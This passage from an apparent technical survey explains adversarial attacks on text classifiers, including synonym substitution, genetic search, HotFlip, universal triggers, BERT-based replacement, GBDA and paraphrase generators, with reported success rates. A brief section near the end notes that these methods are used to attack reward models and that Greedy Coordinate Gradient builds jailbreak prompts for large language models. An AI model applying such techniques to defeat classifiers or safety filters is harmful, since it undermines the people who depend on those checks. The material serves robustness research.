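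PWWS and TextFooler decide at the start the order in which to replace words. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* points out that replacing the three top-ranked words may fail where replacing only the first and third would succeed. At each step, its method takes the best combination found so far and tests several words as the next addition. This takes more queries per step but is meant to avoid unnecessary changes.

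### Breeding combinations of swaps

A genetic algorithm keeps many altered versions of a text at once, so that it can combine swaps from different versions. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) start with 60 copies of the text and make one swap in each. To make a swap, the program picks a word at random, favouring words with many neighbours, and looks up its eight nearest neighbours in the adjusted embedding. It uses a language model to select the four that best fit the surrounding words, then chooses the one that most raises the victim model's confidence in the wrong answer the attacker wants.

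Each version's score is that confidence. If no version has changed the answer, the program builds a new generation of 60. It keeps the highest-scoring version unchanged. To make each of the other 59, it picks two parents, with higher-scoring versions more likely to be chosen, and takes the word at each position from either parent at random. It then makes one more swap in the result. The search ends after 20 generations, and the attack fails if it would have to change more than 20% of a review.

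This attack succeeded on 97% of film reviews and changed 14.7% of the words. A simpler version, which repeatedly made the same kind of swap in a single copy, succeeded on 52%. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another was harder to attack, since the sentences the program could edit averaged only nine words. The attack succeeded 70% of the time on this task, and the single-copy version never did.

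The single-copy version picked its words at random, so the gap between 97% and 52% doesn't show that greedy searches are weak. In tests by Jin and colleagues, TextFooler succeeded against the same kind of review classifier on 99.7% of reviews and changed only 5.1% of the words. But TextFooler also had 50 candidates per word instead of eight, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search either. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) identifies this as a general problem, because papers present their search algorithm as the main contribution but had no consistent benchmark for comparing searches.

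Replacing the same word repeatedly can also make its meaning drift. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) note in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* that Alzantot and colleagues' program can replace a word several times, each time with a neighbour of the latest replacement. When Jia and colleagues joined all such chains in a vocabulary of 50,000 words, one group contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". In their own tests, they allowed only neighbours of the original word.

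### Genetic search in 2026

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) describes GAversary, an update to the genetic approach. GAversary stores each version of a text as a list of changes instead of the full text. To choose a replacement, it hides the word and searches the adjusted GloVe embedding for words that fit the four words on either side. It does not filter replacements by part of speech or sentence similarity.

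Singh and colleagues compared it with two attacks that rank words by importance. BAE takes its candidate replacements from a masked language model, and A2T takes them from an adjusted embedding. The table gives the results on short film reviews. "Convolutional" is a small network with a design from 2014.

| Victim model | Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
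| Convolutional | A2T | 76.8% | 44.3% | 13.7% | 16 |
| Convolutional | BAE | 76.8% | 27.6% | 12.9% | 59 |
| Convolutional | GAversary | 76.8% | 5.8% | 21.4% | 92 |
| BERT | A2T | 84.2% | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 |
| BERT | BAE | 84.2% | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 |
| BERT | GAversary | 84.2% | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 |

The fall to 5.8% is GAversary's best result. On news articles, BERT kept 73.2% accuracy under GAversary's attack, against 81.6% under BAE's. GAversary lowers accuracy more partly because it makes more changes, up to nearly twice as many as BAE on news. The paper gives GAversary's population as 60 versions in one place and 20 in another, so the query counts are a better guide to how much it searched.

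Singh and colleagues did not run TextFooler, whose published results from 2020 look stronger. On short film reviews, it cut the accuracy of a convolutional network from 78.0% to 2.8% and that of BERT from 86.0% to 11.5%, changing fewer words than GAversary in both cases. The comparison is rough because the two teams trained different copies of the models, and GAversary's texts scored higher for similarity to the originals (0.83 against 0.68 for the convolutional network). Still, it gives little reason to think that genetic search now outperforms TextFooler's simple greedy method.

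GAversary has no grammar filter, so it also produced ungrammatical phrases, such as "to describes themselves" in one review and "over per screen" in place of "over the screen" in another. All three attacks sometimes replaced proper names, for example swapping Melbourne for another Australian city, which changes the facts in a news article.

Other recent work changes what the attacker can see. *LBA* (2026) assumes that the attacker sees only the victim model's label and can make only a fixed number of queries, so the attacker cannot use the importance formula or the confidence scores that a genetic algorithm needs. *SEP-Attack* (2026) prepares several altered texts on a group of stand-in models and counts the attack as a success if any of the texts fools the real victim. Earlier attacks transfer poorly between models on long reviews. BERT kept 90.2% accuracy on the texts with which TextFooler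 had fooled a convolutional network. The older attacks are still standard tests, and *RTD-Guard* (2026) evaluates its detection software on attacks that include TextFooler and PWWS.

### Sixty million versions of one text

Suppose a text has ten replaceable words and each has five synonyms. Each of the ten positions then has six options, the original word or one of the five, so the number of versions is

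6 × 6 × … × 6 = 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176.

If word *i* has *k*ᵢ synonyms, the number of versions of a text is the product of all the (1 + *k*ᵢ). A text with ten replaceable words and five synonyms for each has about 60 million versions, and testing them all at a thousand queries a second would take almost 17 hours. TextFooler would test at most 50 swaps in this text, or fewer than one version in a million, so its failure to find an adversarial example doesn't mean that none exists. Jia and colleagues count a median of 10³¹ versions for a long film review, and 10²⁷¹ for the largest. Proving that none of them changes the model's answer requires mathematical bounds instead of a search. Jia and colleagues and, more recently, *S-GBT* (2026) use such bounds to obtain guarantees over synonym lists.

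Enormous as these numbers are, they cover a small part of the ways to say something. Every one of the 60 million versions has the same number of words in the same order, with the same grammar. Take "the plot is dull and slow" again. Swapping synonyms can produce "the plot is drab and sluggish" but none of these:

- "Slow and dull, that's the plot", which changes the order and the emphasis;
- "The plot drags", which says much the same in half as many words;
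- "Not much happens, and it takes two hours", which gives the reasons and leaves the judgement to the reader.

The last one also adds the running time, a detail that no synonym list can supply. A classifier could handle all 60 million versions correctly and still fail on any of these three. Adding more synonyms would not help, because it only adds options at each fixed position.

Replacing phrases as well as single words gives synonym replacement slightly more freedom, though the rest of the sentence keeps its order. The attack in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* looks up pairs of neighbouring words before single ones, partly because replacing words one at a time breaks fixed expressions. "High school" may become "tall school", and "New York" may become "Fresh York". Looked up as pairs, they become "secondary school" and "Empire State". The second swap was enough to make a classifier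 label one business article as science and technology.

### Right on the list, wrong in the sentence

Whether two words in a synonym list mean the same thing depends on the sentence. Chiang and Lee (2022) illustrate this in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* with the review "I highly recommend it". WordNet gives "recommend" one meaning close to "praise", with the synonym "commend", and another close to "push for", with the synonyms "urge" and "advocate". PWWS pools the synonyms of every meaning, so it may try "I highly urge it". WordNet can't prevent this because, as Miller acknowledges, it lists a word's possible meanings but provides no way to tell which one a writer intended.

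A synonym can change a sentence's tone even when its basic meaning is close to that of the original word. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, PWWS changed "this movie was funny as hell" to "this movie was laughable as hell", and the classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative. "Laughable" usually expresses contempt, so a reader who saw only the altered sentence might well consider it negative too.

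Chiang and Lee measured how often PWWS picks a synonym for the wrong meaning of a word. They took 4,140 news texts that PWWS had altered to fool a BERT classifier, and used software to identify the meaning of each original word. Of the 26,600 replacements, 20.2% were synonyms for the right meaning and 75.4% were synonyms for a different one. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word. These figures probably understate the share of acceptable replacements, since the software can misjudge a meaning and a synonym for a closely related meaning may still fit. Chiang and Lee did not ask readers to check the replacements in this test. Even so, most of the replacements would be sound only if the error were very large.

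Embeddings do worse by the same measure. A word has the same position in the embedding in every sentence. For words that TextFooler had changed, Chiang and Lee collected the 30 nearest neighbours in the adjusted embedding. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms for the right meaning, 1.01 were synonyms for another meaning and 1.55 were other forms of the same word. The remaining 27 or so were in none of WordNet's lists for the word. Some of these may still be usable, because WordNet is incomplete, but most of the samples Chiang and Lee looked at were unrelated words.

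The filters meant to catch these errors catch mainly the obvious ones. Mrkšić and colleagues had adjusted the embedding to separate true synonyms from opposites, and similarity between word positions scored 0.98 at that task, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same measure scored only 0.63 at separating synonyms for the right meaning of a word from synonyms for the wrong one.

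Comparing whole sentences worked no better. The encoder gave almost the same similarity score whether Chiang and Lee replaced words with synonyms that fit the sentence, synonyms for a different meaning of the word, or antonyms. Even after they replaced up to ten words with random common ones, similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, while attacks often set the cut-off at about 0.85 or lower. The encoder responds mainly to word overlap, and most of the words were unchanged.

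Raising the cut-off on word similarity introduces grammatical errors. It favours other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", which score as more similar to the original than true synonyms do but are usually ungrammatical in its place. A stricter variant of TextFooler adds a grammar checker, LanguageTool, to remove these errors. To test the checker, Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which it had found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form. LanguageTool then found an average of 0.97 errors per text.

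## Replacement words chosen by gradients or a language model

An attack that uses a synonym list has to find by trial and error which swaps fool the victim model, and it often picks words that don't fit the sentence. The victim model's gradients can show which swaps are likely to cause an error, and a masked language model can supply words that fit.

### Estimating every swap at once

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) presents a white-box attack on classifiers that read text one character at a time. Such a classifier receives each character as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the place for that character and a 0 everywhere else. If the alphabet were only d, l, u and x, the letter "u" would be (0, 0, 1, 0), and swapping it for "x" would subtract 1 from the third place and add 1 to the fourth.

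The loss *J* measures how wrong the model's answer is, so the attacker wants to raise it. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient of *J*, which has an entry *g*ᵢ(*b*) for every symbol *b* at every position *i*, including symbols that don't appear there. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if the input contained slightly more of that symbol at that position. The estimated effect of swapping symbol *a* for symbol *b* is therefore

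Δ*J* ≈ *g*ᵢ(*b*) − *g*ᵢ(*a*).

The table works this out for the word "dull" in a negative review, with invented gradient entries.

| Position | Letter now | d | l | u | x | Best swap | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | d → x | 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5 |
| 2 | u | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | u → l | 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4 |
| 3 | l | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | l → x | 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9 |
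| 4 | l | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | l → d | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |

HotFlip would choose the swap at the third position, which turns "dull" into "duxl". A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols has 13,800 possible single swaps, and testing each would take a separate run of the model. HotFlip instead estimates the effect of every swap from one forward and one backward pass, then ranks them. It treats an inserted or deleted letter as a series of swaps, because the rest of the word shifts along by one place.

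HotFlip combines several edits using beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising altered texts at each step (ten here) and edits them further. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested it on a classifier that sorts news into four topics. In an article about the hundredth birthday of Soweto, a South African township, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the label from World, at 57% confidence, to Science and Technology, at 95%. When allowed to change up to 10% of the characters, the attack produced a wrong label with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of articles.

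The gradient carries no information about meaning. That matters little for typos, which readers can usually undo, but a word-level version of HotFlip could change "good" to "bad". Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore added three hand-written filters. The original word and its replacement had to have similar embeddings and be the same part of speech, and the attack could not replace very common words or swap one form of a word for another. With these filters, the attack found adversarial examples using one or two swaps for only 41 film reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

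### Why the estimate needs checking

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but a swap replaces a whole symbol. Roth and colleagues point out that using the gradient to estimate a swap's effect assumes that the loss changes almost linearly and that the rest of the text stays fixed. They doubt that either assumption usually holds, though searches based on the estimate still tend to succeed.

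In the "dull" example, the second-best swap overall is "dudl", with an estimated rise of 0.6. Suppose that when the model is run on both candidates, "duxl" raises the loss by only 0.35 and "dudl" raises it by 0.70. Choosing by the estimate would then give the weaker edit, "duxl". Many later attacks use the gradient only to make a shortlist. The attack in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) runs the model on the 50 tokens with the best estimates and keeps the one with the best actual loss. HotFlip recalculates the gradient after every edit but still scores edits by their estimates.

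### One phrase for many inputs

An attacker can also look for a single phrase that causes errors wherever it appears. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, apply HotFlip's step to such a phrase. They start with a filler such as "the the the" and put it in front of a batch of texts. They then average the gradient over the batch and look for the replacement that most lowers the loss for the wrong label they want. If *e* is the embedding of the current word and *e′* that of a candidate, the search looks for the smallest value of

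(*e′* − *e*) · ∇*L*,

where ∇*L* is the averaged gradient. The best candidates at each position then go through a beam search that measures their real loss.

For film reviews, the search found the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes". Putting these words in front of positive reviews lowered a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A single trigger word lowered it to 46%, and ten lowered it to 13%. The researchers had to bar words that express sentiment, since otherwise the search could have returned a word like "amazing".

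Triggers also transfer between models. Wallace and colleagues used two natural language inference models to find single words that make a model reject a conclusion that follows from its premise. Putting "nobody" in front of the conclusion cut accuracy on such cases from about 90% to 0.5% or less, both on those two models and on a third not used in the search. They link this to known biases in the training data. Contradictions were much harder to disguise, and the best words lowered accuracy on them by only 8 to 19 points on average.

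A trigger leaves the original review intact, so the correct label rarely changes, but any reader would notice that the trigger is gibberish. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports successful triggers that look natural to people.

### Asking a language model for words

In 2020, three groups replaced the synonym list with a masked language model at about the same time. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) and *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) each describe an attack of the same name. *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces CLARE, which can also change a text's length by merging words.

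| Attack | What the language model receives | Candidates | Filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | the whole sentence, with nothing hidden | BERT's most probable words at each position | sentence similarity; no very common words; no listed antonyms in sentiment tasks |
| BAE | the sentence with a word hidden, or with a blank added beside it | BERT's 50 most probable words | sentence similarity of at least 0.8; same part of speech when replacing |
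| CLARE | the sentence with a word hidden, a blank added, or two neighbouring words behind one blank | every word above a probability threshold, from a small version of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT | sentence similarity; merges only within noun phrases |

BERT-Attack leaves the word it is replacing visible because hiding it discards its meaning. If "cat" is missing from "I like the cat", "dog" fills the gap just as well. Leaving every word visible also lets BERT produce candidates for the whole text in one pass. The disadvantage is that BERT splits rare words into pieces, and the attack has to consider every combination of candidate pieces. With 48 candidates for each piece, a word in three pieces has 48³ = 110,592 possible replacements.

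BERT-Attack and BAE both rank the words by importance and then look for replacements, as TextFooler does. CLARE finds the best replacement, insertion and merger at every position, keeps the most damaging of the three, and then applies the kept edits from most to least damaging. This ordering helps only a little. When restricted to replacements, CLARE succeeded on 66.7% of news texts against BERT-Attack's 63.4%, though the two also used different language models. Allowing all three kinds of edit raised CLARE's success rate to 79.1%.

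Inserting words as well as replacing them can make an attack stronger. BAE's insert-only mode changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", and a BERT classifier then rated the review negative, even though all the original words remained and two of the three added words are positive. On short film reviews, BAE reduced BERT's accuracy to 44.1% when it could only replace words, a weaker attack than TextFooler, which reduced it to 30.7%. When BAE could either replace or insert at each position, accuracy fell to 20.3%.

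Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that replacements from BERT work poorly against a BERT classifier because the two models began with the same parameters. This undercuts the idea behind BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to attack classifiers built on BERT. CLARE's results weakly support their explanation. When it took words from BERT instead of the small RoBERTa, CLARE succeeded about as often (78.4% against 79.1%) but had to change more of the words (8.3% against 6.1%).

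The masked-model attacks produce much more fluent text than TextFooler. The table gives the CLARE team's results on news articles. The original articles had an average perplexity of 62.8. "New errors" are additional mistakes that a grammar checker found in each text.

| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 56.1% | 23.3% | 331.3 | 1.43 |
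| TextFooler with a language-model filter | 23.1% | 21.9% | 144.6 | 1.07 |
| BERT-Attack | 63.4% | 7.9% | 90.6 | 0.25 |
| CLARE | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86.0 | 0.17 |
| CLARE without the probability threshold | 95.7% | 6.8% | 162.8 | 0.71 |

Filtering TextFooler's swaps for fluency more than halved its success rate, because few words on its synonym lists suit the sentence. CLARE instead starts with words that suit the sentence. The last row shows that the threshold lowers the attack's success rate somewhat, since the most damaging words are often improbable.

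### Fits the sentence, reverses the meaning

Like unadjusted embeddings, masked language models do not distinguish synonyms from opposites, because both fit the same contexts. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's example, BERT may predict "bad" as a replacement for "good" in "the food was good". The new sentence is fluent and grammatical, but its sentiment has changed, so a classifier that now labels it negative is correct.

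The attack's search makes antonym substitutions more common than the language model's proposals alone would. Chiang and Lee found that BERT's top 30 candidates for words in news texts included an average of only 0.06 antonyms when the word was hidden and 0.09 when it was visible. But these attacks keep the candidate that lowers the victim model's confidence most, and in a sentiment task an antonym, if there is one, is likely to do that.

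True synonyms were almost as scarce. On average, 0.08 of the 30 candidates were synonyms for the right meaning when the word was hidden, and 0.14 when it was visible, compared with 0.22 for the adjusted embedding. Leaving the word visible helped, as Li and colleagues intended with BERT-Attack, but most candidates still weren't synonyms. They acknowledge that their attack can still choose antonyms or irrelevant words.

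All three attacks filter by sentence similarity, which does not reliably catch such changes. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, ran several attacks on the same BERT news classifier. BERT-Attack succeeded on 79.4% of articles and BAE on 14.3%, although both take their words from BERT. The most obvious difference was the similarity cut-off, which was 0.2 for BERT-Attack and 0.936 for BAE in the software they used. BAE's high cut-off made the attack weaker, but people who judged individual replacements found that it didn't preserve the meaning.

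Hauser and colleagues then added the synonym attacks' requirement that each new word have a similarity of at least 0.5 to the old one in the adjusted embedding. BERT-Attack's success rate dropped to 20.7% and BAE's to 0.3%. Even this loose requirement excluded most of the replacements the two attacks relied on.

### Sampling instead of climbing

Most of the searches so far are greedy. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, use Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard statistical method that wanders among possibilities and spends more time on the better ones. They define how good a text *x* is by

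π(*x*) ∝ *LM*(*x*) × *C*(*ỹ* | *x*),

where *LM*(*x*) is the text's probability according to a language model and *C*(*ỹ* | *x*) is the victim model's probability for a wrong label *ỹ*. A text scores well only if it is both fluent and misleading.

The attack goes through the text word by word. At each word it proposes to replace the word, insert another or delete it, with fixed probabilities for the three. For a replacement, two language models, one reading from the left and one from the right, select 30 candidates that fit. The program then draws one at random, favouring those that give the text a high π. It accepts the move from *x* to the new text *x′* with probability

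α = min{1, [π(*x′*) *g*(*x* | *x′*)] / [π(*x*) *g*(*x′* | *x*)]}.

Here *g*(*x′* | *x*) is the probability of proposing *x′* from *x*. Including it corrects for moves that are easier to propose in one direction than in the other. Suppose the two proposal probabilities are equal. A swap that makes the text half as probable but raises the wrong label from 0.05 to 0.20 has a ratio of 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the program always accepts it. A swap that makes the text half as probable and doesn't affect the label has a ratio of 0.5, so the program accepts it half the time. Accepting some swaps like this lets the attack escape dead ends that would stop a greedy search.

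A white-box version also uses gradients to select candidates, as HotFlip does. It multiplies each word's fluency score by the cosine similarity between the gradient and the change in embedding from the swap. On long film reviews, the black-box version and the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues both succeeded 98.7% of the time. The black-box version called the victim model 1,372 times on average, against 1,428 for the genetic attack, and the white-box version averaged 748 calls. The black-box version's text was slightly more fluent on reviews, with a perplexity of 386 against 421 for the genetic attack, and much more fluent on short inference sentences, at 359 against 834.

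π(*x*) does not depend on the original text, so the sampler can drift away from the original meaning. Zhang and colleagues barred edits to sentiment and negation words in reviews but set no such limit for inference. In one case, the premise describes a man holding a microphone in front of his mouth, and the conclusion is "a male has a device near his mouth". The attack changed the conclusion to "a man has a device near his car", and the victim model switched from "follows" to "neither follows nor contradicts", which is the correct answer for the new sentence.

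### Optimising a table of probabilities

Image attacks follow the gradient to adjust all the pixels at once, which is impossible with whole words. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, get around this by optimising probabilities instead of words. Their attack, GBDA, uses a table Θ with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns each row into probabilities, with most of the probability initially on the original token.

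The victim model then receives mixtures of tokens. If a row gives "dull" 0.6, "drab" 0.3 and "slow" 0.1, the model's input at that position is 0.6 times the embedding of "dull" plus 0.3 times that of "drab" plus 0.1 times that of "slow". These weights can change gradually, so ordinary gradient descent works. To keep the mixtures close to real words, GBDA adds random noise to the table before the softmax and divides by a temperature, a number that pushes each row towards a single token as it shrinks. This is the Gumbel-softmax method. If π̃ stands for the rows that result, the attack minimises

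*L*(Θ) = E[ℓ(π̃, *y*)] + λ₁ · *NLL*(π̃) + λ₂ · ρ(*x*, π̃),

where E is the average over the random noise. The three terms stand for error, fluency and similarity:

- ℓ(π̃, *y*) falls to zero once the victim model scores some wrong label above the correct label *y* by a set margin;
- *NLL*(π̃) is large when a language model finds the text improbable;
- ρ(*x*, π̃) grows as the text's meaning moves away from that of the original *x*, measured by comparing tokens in context.

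The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much fluency and similarity count relative to error. HotFlip and the masked-model attacks reject any edit that fails a test, whereas GBDA can trade a little similarity for a larger error.

After 100 rounds of optimisation, the program draws real tokens from the table until one of the resulting texts fools the model. The attack cut the accuracy of a BERT news classifier from 95.1% to 2.5%. On a second classifier, built on the language model GPT-2, the attack without its fluency term produced "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations" in an article about Turkey's talks with the European Union. With the term, the sentence read much better but its meaning changed, as "The European Commission" became "The eurozone Union" and the talks were with Barcelona instead of Turkey.

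As with HotFlip, the estimated effect may differ from the real one, because a text of whole tokens drawn from the table may not behave like the mixtures. *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far* (Gaiński, 2023) addresses this by fixing one token at a time and re-optimising the rest after each. Guo and colleagues note that the table is far larger than the task requires. For a text of 40 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, it holds 1.2 million numbers, although most successful examples change only a few tokens.

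### Access, cost and what can change

The query counts in the table are averages for long film reviews. They come from different papers and victim models, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Method | Access to the victim model | Queries | What keeps the text fluent | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | full | one forward and one backward run per text kept at each step | nothing beyond its filters | characters, or single words |
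| Universal triggers | full, for the model used in the search | none per text once found | nothing | an added phrase only |
| BERT-Attack | scores | 454 | BERT | single words |
| BAE | scores | 592 | BERT | replaced and inserted words |
| CLARE | scores | no count; about 7 seconds per text | RoBERTa | replaced, inserted and merged words |
| Metropolis–Hastings | scores, or full for the faster version | 1,372, or 748 with gradients | two language models and the target π | replaced, inserted and deleted words; replacements only with gradients |
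| GBDA | full for a stand-in model, then labels only | 116, after optimising on the stand-in | a term in the loss | any token, but not the length |

GBDA makes few queries to the victim model because it optimises the table on another model. Guo and colleagues used a GPT-2 classifier for this step, then drew up to 1,000 texts from the table and tried them on BERT until one changed the label. BERT's accuracy on the reviews fell from 93.0% to 8.5%. The attacker needs a stand-in model trained for the same task, but not the victim's confidence scores. Relaxing the similarity term made the texts transfer better but also changed them more.

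CLARE and the black-box sampler can change a text's length, so in principle they can turn any text into any other, but limits on edits and similarity keep the result close to the original. All of these methods add, drop or exchange words one at a time rather than composing a sentence as a whole, so in practice they cannot rewrite "the plot is dull and slow" as "Not much happens, and it takes two hours".

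These methods automated or removed different parts of the hand-written attacks. HotFlip replaced trial and error with a calculation but kept human-designed filters for meaning. The masked-model attacks dropped the synonym list but brought back some of its restrictions as an antonym list (BERT-Attack) and a part-of-speech check (BAE). The sampler added fluency to its objective and kept a list of words it could not change in reviews. GBDA comes closest to having no linguistic rules, because a person sets only its weights, but its edits are no better at preserving meaning. In one inference example, it changed "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value", which reverses the claim about a pesticide limit.

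Both methods are still in use in 2026. Tamber and colleagues use HotFlip swaps and replacements from ModernBERT, a newer masked language model, to attack the ranking models in search engines and the reward models that score chatbot answers during training. They also place Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a 2023 method, in the same family as HotFlip. It uses gradients to choose tokens for prompts that lead large language models to give harmful answers, so it has no original text whose meaning it must preserve.

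## Models that rewrite the whole text

Learned generators can rewrite text in ways that word swaps can't, but only the generator's training and any checks the attacker adds keep the new text close to the original. The early generators differ mainly in how they address this problem.

### Searching a generator's internal code

*Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) describes a way to change text gradually. The method trains a generative adversarial network to turn a list of 100 numbers into a sentence, so that similar lists tend to produce similar sentences. In this kind of network, a generator produces samples and a second network learns to tell them from real data, and each improves by competing with the other. Another network, the inverter, converts a sentence back into its list of numbers.

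Let *G* be the generator, *I* the inverter and *F* the victim model. To attack a sentence *x*, the program looks for the list of numbers *z* that is closest to *I*(*x*) and whose sentence gets a different answer:

minimise ‖*z* − *I*(*x*)‖ subject to *F*(*G*(*z*)) ≠ *F*(*x*).

The search needs only the victim model's labels. It tries 100 random points within a distance of 0.01 of *I*(*x*), then 100 within 0.02, and so on until the model's label changes. A faster version starts with a wide range and narrows it, which takes about a quarter of the time.

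Zhao and colleagues tried this on natural language inference. In one example, the premise is that a man in shorts is grilling, and the conclusion "The man is walking his dog" contradicts it. Changing the conclusion to "The man is walking by the dog" fooled the least accurate of three classifiers (62%). To fool the most accurate (89%), the program had to change it further, to "A man is winning a race". This sentence still contradicts the premise, but it is not a paraphrase of the original conclusion.

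The program moved an average of 0.12 from the starting point to fool the weakest classifier and 0.26 to fool the strongest, so the simple search would need roughly 1,200 and 2,600 queries respectively. In a pilot study with 20 sentence pairs, people judged 58% of the sentences that fooled the strongest classifier to be similar to the originals, compared with 81% for a weaker one. The method assumes that small steps keep the correct label. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that larger steps may not, which makes the method least reliable against the strongest classifiers.

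### Choosing the sentence structure

Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, trained their generator on paraphrases made by back-translation, which means translating a text into another language and back. A Czech–English collection already had an English version of each sentence, and translating the Czech side gave a second one, producing more than 50 million pairs. A parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, then labelled the sentences, and the network learned to rewrite one version of a sentence in the structure of the other.

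To use the network, an attacker picks a template that gives only the top levels of a sentence's structure, such as a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. One model expands the template into a full structure, and another writes a sentence to fit it. With a template that starts with a prepositional phrase, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". A sentiment classifier that labeled the original correctly got the paraphrase wrong.

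Iyyer and colleagues tried ten templates on each text. At least one paraphrase fooled the classifier on 41.8% of film-review sentences, compared with 20.2% for ten ordinary back-translations, which mostly change words and keep the structure. On an inference task, the figures were 33.8% and 20.4%. The generator uses no information from the victim model, so these rates come from varying the sentence structure alone.

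Some sentences do not fit some templates. One template turned a line about *Star Trek*'s Captain Picard into "oh, come on captain picard, the borg line for everything". Filters for word overlap and similarity removed many of these failures, but not all. Crowdworkers labelled 100 of the review paraphrases that had fooled the classifier, and their labels matched the original labels 77% of the time.

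### Turning paraphrases into rules

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, also used back-translation, through French and Portuguese, but turned the results into replacement rules. Their program first generates paraphrases of a sentence until one changes the victim model's answer. It scores how well a paraphrase *x′* preserves the meaning of *x* by

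*S*(*x*, *x′*) = min(1, *P*(*x′* | *x*) / *P*(*x* | *x*)),

where *P*(*x′* | *x*) is the probability that translating *x* out and back gives *x′*. The division is needed because a sentence with many good paraphrases spreads its probability among them. Suppose a paraphrase has a probability of 0.05. If the original sentence also comes back with a probability of 0.05, the score is 1. If the original comes back with a probability of 0.40, the score is only 0.125.

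The program then generalises from each success. If changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" fools the model, it proposes several rules, including replacing "what" with "which" everywhere and replacing it only before a noun. It drops rules that preserve the meaning less than 90% of the time. Replacing "what" everywhere fails this test because it also turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?". The program selects the remaining rules that break as many different predictions as possible, and a person accepts or rejects each one.

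| Rule | Task | Correct answers it broke |
|---|---|---|
| "What" before a noun → "Which" | questions about images | 3.9% |
| "Who is" → "Who's", and similar contractions | questions about images | 3.3% |
| "color" → "colour" | questions about images | 2.2% |
| "?" → "??" | reading comprehension | 3% |
| "is" → "was" | review sentiment | 4% |
| "film" → "movie" | review sentiment | 1% |

A person might write rules like these, but few people would guess which ones break a given model. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or language processing to write rules for the same models. Their rules broke 3.0% of correct answers about images and 3.3% of correct review labels. After the same experts removed the program's rules that they thought changed the meaning, the remaining rules broke 14.2% and 10.9%. Checking the program's rules was also faster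 than writing new ones, taking 10.1 minutes instead of 16.9 for images and 5.4 instead of 12.9 for reviews.

The program's advantage was in finding rules that apply to many texts. On single texts, crowdworkers with ten attempts each produced a valid adversarial example about as often as the program did (34% against 36% for image questions, and 25% against 26% for reviews). The rates were highest, at 45% and 33%, when workers chose from the program's five best candidates. The program still needed human judgement, because the experts accepted on average only 8.7 of its 20 rules for image questions, though they accepted 17.3 of 20 for reviews.

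### Changing the product but not the opinion

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *CAT-Gen*, don't try to preserve the full meaning. They change an attribute of the text that should have no effect on the correct label. For example, a happy review of a knife and a happy review of a phone case describe different things, but both are positive. They attacked a sentiment classifier for Amazon reviews, using ten product categories as the attribute. Their generator, also called CAT-Gen, works in three stages:

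1. **Learn to copy.** An encoder turns a review into numbers, and a decoder learns to reproduce the review from those numbers and a code for its category. A separate classifier learns to recognise categories from 60,000 reviews of each. These include equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so that the category says little about the sentiment.
2. **Learn to switch category.** The decoder receives the code for a different category, and the category classifier's error pushes the output towards it. A second error term keeps the new review close to the original. As in GBDA, the decoder passes on mixtures of words so that gradients can flow through it.
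3. **Search for the most damaging category.** The program writes a version of the review for each of the other categories and keeps the one that the sentiment classifier gets most wrong.

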